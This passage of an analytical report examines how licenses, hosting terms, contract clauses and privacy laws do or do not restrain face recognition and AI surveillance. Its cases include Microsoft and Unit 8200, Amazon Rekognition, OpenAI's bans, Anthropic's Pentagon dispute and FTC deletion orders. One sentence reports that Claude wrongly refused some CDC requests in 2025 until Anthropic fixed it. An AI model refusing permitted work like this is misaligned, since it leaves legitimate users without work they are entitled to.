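UniFace lists other recognizers with permissive licenses, including AdaFace (MIT) and EdgeFace (BSD), and includes a warning about training data. Several of the face detectors on its permissive list were trained on WIDER FACE, a dataset released for non-commercial research. A company could choose only MIT-licensed files and still have a system that depends on restricted photographs, starting with face detection.

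### Photographs of one's own

Large companies can train on pictures they already have. *Beyond Real Faces* lists a Facebook training set of 500 million photographs of 10 million people, larger than any public research dataset it covers. The terms on a university's dataset are irrelevant to a company like that. However, the people in a company's photographs may not have agreed to their use. Science News' *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?* cites an estimate that Clearview AI has gathered more than 60 billion images from Instagram, Facebook and elsewhere without consent.

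Smaller companies can buy pictures or pay people to pose. InsightFace's *Trust, Privacy & Responsible Face AI* states that its training data may include public research datasets, bought collections, private collections with consent and synthetic data. The leading seller of face network licenses in these threads may therefore use most of the substitutes itself.

Face pictures made with consent don't have to be expensive. The project whose scans Microsoft used for DigiFace-1M estimated the cost of rendering 100,000 pictures at $7,200. At that rate, the 1.22 million pictures in DigiFace-1M would cost about $88,000. But they are worse training data than real photographs because the rendered faces look unnatural. A network trained on 1.2 million of them scored 86.37 percent on five standard tests, more than 8 points below one trained on half a million real photographs.

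### Synthetic faces

Newer synthetic datasets come from image generators and do much better. In *SteerFace*, Mi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University and the technology company Tencent trained a generator on about 490,000 photographs of 10,575 real people from the CASIA-WebFace dataset. An existing face network computed an embedding for each photograph, and the generator learned to draw a face that fits a given embedding. The researchers then used it to generate 50 pictures each of 10,000 people who don't exist, and trained a new recognition network on those pictures.

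An embedding also contains traces of the lighting and color in the original photograph, and earlier generators copied them. Mi and colleagues shifted each embedding in a random direction during training to stop the generator from relying on these traces. This raised the recognition network's average score on the five tests of whether two photographs show the same person from 91.84 to 93.72 percent. The score rose to 94.37 percent with 1.2 million synthetic pictures, compared with 94.78 percent for a network trained on the real photographs.

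The gap of about one point is relative to CASIA-WebFace, which is small and dates from 2014. A vendor would compare a synthetic dataset with the best real data it could get, and that gap is larger. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and Ouédraogo (2026) write in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* that networks trained on synthetic faces now rival those trained on real ones, but in *Beyond Real Faces* the best synthetic dataset, VariFace, gives an average of 97.22 percent on three tests, against 99.14 for Glint360K. That is about three times as many errors (2.78 against 0.86 percent), and VariFace isn't available for download.

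Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition*, trained the same network design on several datasets and also ran harder tests. In the table, the third column is the average over the five standard tests. The fourth is the share of same-person pairs that the network accepts on IJB-C, a difficult test set, at a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 10,000 different-person pairs. The last is how often the right person ranks first in searches with small, blurry faces.

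| Training data | Kind | Standard tests | IJB-C | Blurry faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M | Real | 97.28% | 96.67% | 73.81% |
| Arc2Face | Synthetic | 95.99% | 92.66% | 65.71% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | 94.74% | 86.66% | 57.59% |
| DCFace | Synthetic | 92.89% | 83.56% | 53.88% |
| Vec2Face | Synthetic | 92.72% | 56.16% | 57.48% |

A model trained on DCFace scores about four points lower on the standard tests than one trained on WebFace4M. On IJB-C, it misses 16.4 percent of true pairs, compared with 3.3 percent for the WebFace4M model. A model trained on Vec2Face does almost as well as the DCFace model on the standard tests but misses 44 percent of true pairs on IJB-C. The datasets differ in size, which probably explains part of the gap, but the whole gap matters to a deployer.

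Companies that switch to synthetic faces to avoid scraped photographs often still depend on them indirectly. Arc2Face comes closest to real data, but the system behind it was trained on 42 million real photographs, and Vidal and colleagues concede that it wasn't primarily designed to avoid web-scraped data. Most of the others are based on CASIA-WebFace, whose legal status is disputed. Mi and colleagues offer it as an example of legally compliant data, while *Beyond Real Faces* calls it legally and ethically questionable because its makers collected the pictures from IMDb without asking for consent.

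### Whether the gap would stop a deployer

The best synthetic datasets are probably good enough for a door lock or a phone. Police searches after a crime are harder because the pictures are often poor. On blurry faces, a model trained on the synthetic dataset DCFace puts the right person among the top five in 60 of 100 searches, compared with 77 for one trained on the real faces in WebFace4M. An investigator would notice the difference but might well accept it if the tool were cheap.

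The gap would matter most for live watchlists, because they need a far stricter threshold than the one false match in 10,000 used for IJB-C. It is likely to widen at such a threshold, though this is an extrapolation, since Vidal and colleagues' table has no stricter threshold. A start-up that trained only on synthetic faces would probably lose a contract for live face recognition to an established vendor.

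*Science News* describes an experiment in which a network trained on 10,000 synthetic faces was right 75 percent of the time, against 85 percent for one trained on 10,000 real faces, but its accuracy varied only a third as much between African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. A police force worried about discrimination claims might value that consistency, but would be unlikely to accept a ten-point drop in accuracy to get it.

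The gap would hold back few deployers, because those that want live recognition can also buy a license, download AuraFace or buy a finished product.

### Face recognition for Flock cameras

A company can also choose not to offer a feature, even if no license forbids it, and another company may then offer it. Many US police departments use Flock's license plate cameras. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has said, "We will not add facial recognition to our devices." On September 29, Koebler (2026) reported in *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition to Flock* that VIDIZMO, a video analysis company, was offering to add it instead.

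In May, a VIDIZMO salesperson wrote to the deputy police chief of Johnson City, Tennessee, that its software could combine Flock data with body camera footage, so that investigators could search all of it "by face, vehicle, or object in seconds". VIDIZMO's chief executive, Nadeem Khan, said that an agency can import clips it has exported under its own authorized access, and that Flock had not been involved or informed. Flock's promise covers its own devices, so it doesn't stop the police from running other software on clips they have exported.

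So far this is only an offer. Khan told Koebler that VIDIZMO had not run face recognition on Flock footage and had not built the export tool it advertised, and the Johnson City police said they didn't take a call with the company. In a newsletter the same day, *Surveillance Finds a Way*, Koebler (2026) wrote that "one company's red line is another company's business opportunity". The evidence supports the opportunity but doesn't show whether VIDIZMO can turn it into a deployment, and Flock might yet make exports harder. Still, the gap Flock left attracted a seller that had been offering face recognition to police for only about six months.

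### One police force with and without the restriction

Suppose a town's police force has 20 investigators who want to compare stills from shop cameras with the force's arrest photographs. A programmer on the staff has built a prototype with buffalo_l. The force's lawyer reads the research-only term and tells the programmer to stop. What happens next depends on the alternatives:

- The force can ask InsightFace for a license, at a price it will learn only by asking.
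- The programmer can switch to AuraFace, recompute the gallery and test a new threshold. If that takes five days at $600 a day (invented figures), it costs $3,000.
- The force can buy a product. VIDIZMO's email quoted prices "from just $127 per user per month", according to Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026). For 20 users that is 20 × 127 × 12 = $30,480 a year, and possibly more, since this is a starting price.

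The force switches to AuraFace unless InsightFace charges less than $3,000 for a license. Because of the restriction, the force spends $3,000 and a week on the switch, but the deployment still goes ahead. A clause banning law enforcement use would have had the same result, because the force wasn't going to buy a license anyway.

If the lawyer also rejects AuraFace because nobody outside fal knows what it was trained on, the force has to pay $30,480 a year for a product or go without. A small town might go without, in which case the restriction has prevented a deployment. A force that already planned to buy a product would have paid the $30,480 anyway.

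By the same arithmetic, if every free face network came with an enforceable ban on police use, this force's cost would rise from a one-time $3,000 to about $30,000 a year. It would rise no further as long as vendors with their own photographs kept selling to the police.

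## Restrictions on hosted models that the provider can cut off

The programmer who built a face search prototype with buffalo_l kept the weights on the police force's own computer, so InsightFace could not see the prototype or switch it off. If the prototype had sent each still to a hosted model, the provider would have had the customer's name, billing records and a record of every search, and could have ended the project by closing the account.

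Hosting therefore changes the fourth condition, detection and action. Makers of open-weight models seem never to have sued over a forbidden use, but a hosting company doesn't need to sue because it can stop the service. A customer who objects then has to go to court.

### What a provider can see

How much a provider can see and stop depends on how the customer gets the model.

| Arrangement | What the provider can see | How it can stop a use |
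|---|---|---|
| Account on the provider's own service | Inputs, outputs, volume, account details | Refuse single requests or close the account |
| Customer's own data and software on rented cloud servers | Volume, location and type of services, usually not the content | Disable the services |
| Model installed in the customer's private or classified system | Little or nothing | Withhold the next model |
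| Product that a reseller builds on the provider's service | The reseller's traffic, perhaps not the end customers | Press the reseller to act, or cut off all its customers |

Encryption matters most for rented servers, where a customer can encrypt its files before uploading them and keep the key, so the provider can't read them. A hosted model normally needs readable input, so its provider could inspect what arrives, but many business contracts promise that the provider's staff won't look or that the provider will keep no copy. Customers have good reasons to want these promises. A hospital doesn't want a cloud company reading its scans, and a provider that read everything its customers uploaded would itself be conducting surveillance.

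Providers can also be wrong about who the customer is. A police unit can sign up under a contractor's name, and a banned user can open a new account. A customer whose account is closed still has its photographs, which are all it needs to rebuild a gallery with another face recognition model.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The system had run since 2022 in a separate area of Azure, with most of the data in the Netherlands. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the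 company and the unit.

Microsoft's own checks had not uncovered this. In May 2025, after earlier press reports, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

After the August report, Microsoft ordered another review, with the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers examined Microsoft's business records, including financial statements and internal messages, but did not open the military's files, which Microsoft treats as private customer content. These records supported parts of the report, such as how much storage the Israeli defense ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of cloud storage and AI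 services for a unit within the ministry. Other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

This is a fairly clear case of a provider enforcing a surveillance term against a state. Microsoft acted in about seven weeks, without going to court or reviewing any recordings. But it needed journalists' reporting to know where to look, and probably also pressure from its employees, some of whom had been protesting for months.

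The surveillance seems to have moved rather than stopped. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 took the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, well before Microsoft disabled anything, and intelligence sources said that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment, and nobody has confirmed publicly where the recordings went. The newspaper put the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would carry that much in about a week:

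8,000 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 640,000 seconds, or 7.4 days.

A customer with a good connection can move even an enormous archive off the provider's servers, and it learns of a press report at the same time as the provider. Unit 8200 still had to move its data and lost some AI services, which raised its costs, but there is no public estimate of how much.

### Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition

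Rekognition, Amazon's hosted service for analyzing images and video, can find objects, read text and compare faces. On June 10, 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would stop police from using the service's face recognition for one year. It said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

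The restriction in Amazon's service terms covers only police departments that use Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and it makes an exception for finding missing people. Police can still use Rekognition to search video for a red car, and a shop can still use it to compare faces.

A few months before the announcement, Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, told the PBS program Frontline that he didn't think the company knew how many police departments were using its face recognition. The best-known customer, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, searched a collection of about 300,000 arrest photographs. Amazon advised police to disregard matches below 99 percent, but the office told Gizmodo in 2019 that it didn't set a threshold. Each request to the service can include a threshold, so Amazon could have enforced its advice by rejecting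 police requests that lacked one, but it did not. Publishers of model weights have no such means of enforcement.

The sheriff's office suspended its use of Rekognition after the announcement, so the moratorium interrupted at least one working system. Amazon never published a list of its police customers, so it is harder to find out what the others did. Replacing the service would not have been difficult, since companies such as Clearview AI kept selling face search to police.

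It was unclear from the start whether Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition covered federal agencies. Amazon had presented the software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement in 2018, and it wouldn't answer when TechCrunch asked about federal agencies in June 2020. The question came up again in January 2024, when the news site FedScoop found an FBI project called Tyr in the Justice Department's public inventory of its AI uses. The FBI planned to use Rekognition to search lawfully acquired images and video for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". The inventory described the project as just starting.

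Amazon answered that Rekognition has many features that don't compare faces and that nothing in the inventory showed a breach. This is probably right under the wording of the terms. If Tyr only detects weapons, the moratorium doesn't cover it. If Tyr also compares faces, the moratorium may cover it, depending on whether the FBI counts as a "police department", a term Amazon has never clearly defined.

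The public learned about Tyr because the government requires agencies to list their AI projects. Amazon presumably knew that the FBI was a customer but had no reason to announce it. A provider that can see a use and interprets its terms as allowing it will not tell anyone, and outsiders can't check that interpretation.

### OpenAI's "Peer Review" accounts

OpenAI's policies prohibit communications surveillance and unauthorized monitoring of individuals, including for governments that want to suppress people's rights. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned for work on a surveillance tool. OpenAI called the group "Peer Review" and judged that its operators were probably in China. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, during Chinese business hours, and in a volume that suggested people typing rather than a program.

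The operators used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, looked for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify these claims, and the pitches are weak evidence of what the tool did. The operators also asked ChatGPT to translate and analyze screenshots, including announcements of protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities.

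One account used ChatGPT to correct the tool's code. The model that appeared most often in the code was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, run through Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own computer. OpenAI found no sign that the tool itself ran on OpenAI's models and could not tell whether anyone had put the code into use.

The case allows an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of release, because two companies had terms that bore on the same project.

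| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Part in the project | Writing, translation, correcting code | Apparently the model that would analyze the posts |
| Relevant term | No communications surveillance or unauthorized monitoring | No espionage, and no collection of sensitive personal information without a legal right to it |
| What it could see | The prompts and the answers | Nothing after the download |
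| What it could do | Ban the accounts | Write to, or sue, people it couldn't identify |

OpenAI learned about the project only because the operators described it to ChatGPT. If they had written their own pitches and corrected their own code, they could have run the same tool on the same model without any company noticing. Meta had even less information, because this version of Llama is a file of under five gigabytes that works on a computer with no internet connection. Meta's term is also weaker than it looks when the customer is a state, because a Chinese security agency would say that Chinese law gives it the right to collect the information.

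OpenAI wrote that judging the effect of the operation would require information from others, including "operators of any open-source models". With Ollama, the operator is the user, in this case the suspect, so no third party has logs to share.

Nothing suggests that the bans stopped the tool. They cut off an assistant that helped build and sell it but left in place the part that would have done the monitoring. The same account had worked on other code that named Alibaba's Qwen and a DeepSeek model, so the operators knew of replacements for both companies' products. The bans may have slowed the operators a little, and the published report at least warned the protesters.

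### Anthropic's surveillance clause

The best-documented dispute over a surveillance clause is between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. Most of the facts here come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what neither side contested.

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own version, Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and "mass surveillance of Americans". The surveillance clause gave people in other countries no comparable protection.

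Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scored the prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. Judge Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic's ability to enforce the policy was therefore close to that of a licensor of open weights, except that Anthropic knew who its customer was and could refuse to supply the next model.

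Anthropic could see little of how the military used its models, as the only known case of an Anthropic executive asking about a particular operation shows. The executive asked a software vendor that supported the Pentagon, and the vendor's customer heard about it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then confirmed that the company had no objection to the use.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel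 companies to supply it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon made the designation formal and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. The dispute was over whether the surveillance clause should exist, and nobody had accused the Pentagon of breaking it.

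### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon holds that US law already limits what the military may do to Americans, and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. Congress and the president, unlike Anthropic, answer to voters for those laws. There is also a serious practical concern that if every AI company wrote its own rules, an officer would need to know which company's model was inside a tool before knowing how to use it. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, that keeping this kind of control makes a critical supplier unreliable.

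In his public statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he objected that "lawful" covers too much. In his emails to Michael, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written for, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

This disagreement depends on how good the law is. US intelligence agencies can buy records about Americans, including location data, from commercial data brokers, according to an advisory panel's report that the Director of National Intelligence released in 2023. When analysts had to read such records one at a time, the number of analysts somewhat limited how much an agency could examine. A model can read all of them, and buying them is as lawful as before. On this point Anthropic's case is fairly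 strong. The Pentagon can still reply that Congress should close the gap, since a company can drop its clause at any time and an agency can choose a company without one.

The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to switch to another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

Before delivering a model, a developer can also train it to refuse certain requests, and this works even in a system the developer can't reach. The Pentagon worried that Anthropic might secretly change Claude's behavior in this way. Refusals can go wrong. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving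 it, and Judge Lin found nothing in the government's file explaining why those tests would miss hidden changes.

### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures on March 26 while the case continued. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war.

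On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a hearing. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely backed away from its claim that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude. It also had trouble explaining a March 4 email, sent the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

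The judge's ruling protects Anthropic from punishment but does not require the Pentagon to accept the surveillance clause. She wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, so it can refuse to buy a model that comes with the clause.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law was meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

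Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon may treat another supplier's surveillance clauses as a security risk even if the company complies with every law, hides nothing and has no access to the installed model. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticizes the ruling for the uncertainty it creates for contractors.

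Neither ruling is final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government's appeal against Judge Lin's March order is on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit case ends. Axios expected the government to appeal her August ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

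### The suppliers that took over

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that the move away from Anthropic was nearly complete and that the Pentagon had begun to deploy other companies' models, adapted for military use.

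The replacements may still carry some conditions. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement just as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Outsiders can't compare the agreements properly without seeing the contracts.

It is also impossible to say that any surveillance moved from Claude to another model, because there is no public evidence that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or planned to. Anthropic's refusal did burden the Pentagon, which spent about seven months replacing a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". But if an office in the Pentagon wanted to analyze Americans' records in bulk, it now has at least three other companies to ask, and in January Hegseth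 ordered the department to get "any lawful use" from each of them.

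## Orders under privacy and consumer law

The Pentagon avoided Anthropic's surveillance clause by changing suppliers. A privacy law is harder to avoid because it applies to every company in its territory, whether or not the data or model has a license. The largest payments over face recognition have been made under such laws.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a private company to inform people and get a written release before it scans their faces. Someone whose face is scanned without permission can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Facebook settled for $650 million over a feature that suggested names for people in photographs. The federal appeals court ruling *In re Clearview AI* (7th Cir. 2026) also lists settlements of $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap. Texas, which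 has its own biometric law, got $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent Meta in 2024. No licensor is known to have collected money over a surveillance use that its license forbade.

In November 2021, Facebook also announced that it would switch off its face recognition feature and delete the face templates of more than a billion people, though it kept the underlying software. But the companies in these settlements mostly collected faces from users of their own apps. The laws have done much less against companies that download a research dataset or police forces that buy a finished product.

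### The suits over Diversity in Faces

IBM made its Diversity in Faces dataset from one million Flickr photographs in Yahoo's YFCC100M collection. Its researchers measured each face in ten ways, including the distances between features, symmetry and skin color, so that others could check whether their own datasets were varied enough. The terms allowed only non-commercial research and forbade users from identifying anyone. IBM was stricter than the University of Washington had been with MegaFace. Applicants filled out a questionnaire, and a researcher checked that each had a legitimate research purpose before emailing a temporary link.

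In 2020 two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the face recognition company FaceFirst. IBM's dataset included at least 61 of Vance's nearly 19,000 public photographs and 24 of Janecyk's 1,669. They argued that the companies had obtained their biometric data without the notice and written release that BIPA requires, and had profited from it. Because the claims did not depend on IBM's terms, a company could have followed those terms and still violated the statute.

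The suits produced sworn evidence of what people did with the files, which the MegaFace download records lack. According to *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), two people linked to Microsoft downloaded the dataset in February 2019. One, a contractor, was designing a test for a face recognition product that Microsoft was thinking of acquiring. He ran Microsoft's software on some of the pictures and gave up because they didn't look like passport or driver's license photographs. The other, a graduate student intern, was studying how people judge similar faces. She looked through the pictures for about half an hour and found that the dataset didn't have several pictures of the same person, which she needed.

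It is doubtful that testing a product for a possible purchase is non-commercial research, yet the contractor passed IBM's check. The judge had no reason to decide whether he had broken the terms. Both downloads ended in a brief look, which supports treating a download request as weak evidence of use. (Two people at one company can't tell us what Hikvision did with MegaFace.)

Amazon gave a similar account. It said that three of its research scientists had evaluated the dataset and that it had downloaded the dataset only in Washington and Georgia, according to Biometric Update's *Similar arguments to have biometric data privacy suits thrown out*. The law firm Willkie (2022) reports that neither company decided to use the dataset.

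Judge James Robart ruled for both companies on October 17, 2022. BIPA doesn't apply outside Illinois, so Vance and Janecyk had to show that the relevant events took place "primarily and substantially" there. Microsoft's contractor and intern had worked in Washington and New York, and other companies had collected the photographs and measured the faces. The best remaining link to Illinois was that Microsoft might have stored encrypted fragments of the dataset in a Chicago data center, but the judge held that this would not be enough. The unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft also failed, because nobody had shown that it gained anything from the biometric data.

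Google won on similar grounds in 2024. The parties agreed to end the cases against IBM and FaceFirst, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*, which mentions no payments. The outcome might have been different for a company that evaluated the dataset at a Chicago office and then trained a product on it.

The Microsoft case also shows how hard it is to trace a dataset inside a large company. In 2021 Microsoft first said that any cloud copy the contractor had made was probably in San Antonio and Chicago, then corrected this to Washington or California. It never confirmed whether he had stored a copy in the cloud, though it found the intern's copy on a research server in New York. A university that withdraws a dataset can't expect every recipient to trace its copies any better.

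### What Everalbum had to delete

A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy models it trained on wrongly obtained data. The best-known order involving faces comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive and unfair business practices.

Everalbum, a California company, ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them, and turned it on for everyone. From May 2018 it let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union choose whether to use the feature. Other users had no choice until April 2019, although Everalbum had been telling users since July 2018 that it would apply face recognition only if they activated it. All four places had laws on biometric data, so Everalbum probably changed the product because of those laws, before any regulator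 acted.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum had also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to make four training sets. It used a network trained on one of these sets in the app and in the face recognition services it sold to businesses. It had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* sets out what the company had to do. The final order is dated May 7, 2021, which gives these deadlines:

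1. By June 6, delete all photographs and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
2. By August 5, delete the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them.
3. By August 5, delete every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

The words "in part" matter because every training picture slightly adjusts the same weights, so developers cannot simply remove one group's photographs from a trained network. Even if only one in a hundred training pictures came from Ever, the whole network had to be deleted.

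Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, but had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. The FTC can demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer, and the order normally lasts 20 years. But the order doesn't require anyone to inspect the servers or test the replacement network for traces of the old pictures, so the proof of deletion is mainly the company's word.

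### What a deletion order can't recover

The Everalbum order binds the company, its successors and staff, and people who knowingly act together with them. If Everalbum had posted one of its networks online, strangers who downloaded it would not be bound, so the company could comply by deleting its own file while their copies kept working. The deletion clause also doesn't require the company to recall software from its business customers. Deletion therefore works best when a company has not shared its weights, which the FTC's description suggests was mostly true of Everalbum.

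The order is harder to apply to a new network trained to reproduce the old one's embeddings. Much of the new network's ability would come from Ever users' data, but it is arguable whether the company developed it "using" their biometric information.

Everalbum, which renamed itself Paravision, closed the Ever app in September 2020, before the order. In a compliance report sworn in May 2022, Paravision said that it had filed the deletion statements and that it sold face recognition to businesses and governments. It described its technology as among the highest ranked in the United States and the world. It said it trained only on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and purchased pictures whose sellers had to obtain consent.

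On this account, Paravision lost some models under the order and had to replace them, but the order didn't drive it out of the market. The company could use other data in place of its users' photographs, including public datasets that the order didn't cover.

Vendors that sell to police rarely make statements about dataset licenses, but Paravision says in the report that it reviews all applicable licenses for the public datasets it uses. It doesn't name any dataset it rejected, so the statement doesn't show that a research-only term ever restricted its work. The company also sets its own limits, saying it sells for law enforcement, defense and intelligence only in the United States, its close allies and other democracies, and only where it believes the rules are sufficient.

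### Later deletion orders

The FTC had let companies keep their technology in earlier settlements. According to the JOLT Digest, Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum deletion an "important course correction" and contrasted it with cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but kept their algorithms. Losing a model may be a more serious penalty than a fine for a company that can pay the fine out of revenue. Everalbum paid no fine because the FTC could seek penalties only for later violations of the order, at up to $43,280 each. In a letter about the case, the FTC urged Congress to allow penalties for first offenses.

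The agency has used the same remedy since. In 2022 it made the weight-loss company WW delete algorithms built with data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it required Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete models derived from customers' videos that Ring's staff had improperly reviewed.

The order most relevant to surveillance came that December, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers. The agency banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also made the chain delete the pictures and the models built from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same. This last requirement goes further than the Everalbum order, but it works only if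 Rite Aid knows who has copies. Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban only prevented it from starting again.

### Clearview AI's private customers

Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces, links each result to the web page where it found the photograph. That page may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics. Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in camera footage. After the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, Twitter, Google and Facebook demanded that it stop scraping their sites, but none is known to have sued. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and groups of individuals sued, relying largely on BIPA.

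The May 2022 settlement of the ACLU's case permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA, which would be nearly impossible for billions of pictures of strangers. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out and could not sell to state or local police in Illinois for five years.

The Seventh Circuit writes that since the settlement "at the latest", Clearview's only customers have been government agencies and their contractors. Clearview had told a court in May 2020 that it would close its private accounts, so the settlement may have ended few of them. But it turned a promise the company could have withdrawn into an order a court can enforce. A shop can still buy other face recognition software to compare customers with its own watchlist, and PimEyes, another face search engine, is open to the public.

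### A settlement paid in shares

The other suits became one class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose biometric data was in Clearview's database. One lawyers' estimate valued Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024. Damages of $1,000 each to 225,000 Illinois residents would have equaled that amount. A retired judge who mediated the talks said that Clearview couldn't pay a judgment even in the tens of millions.

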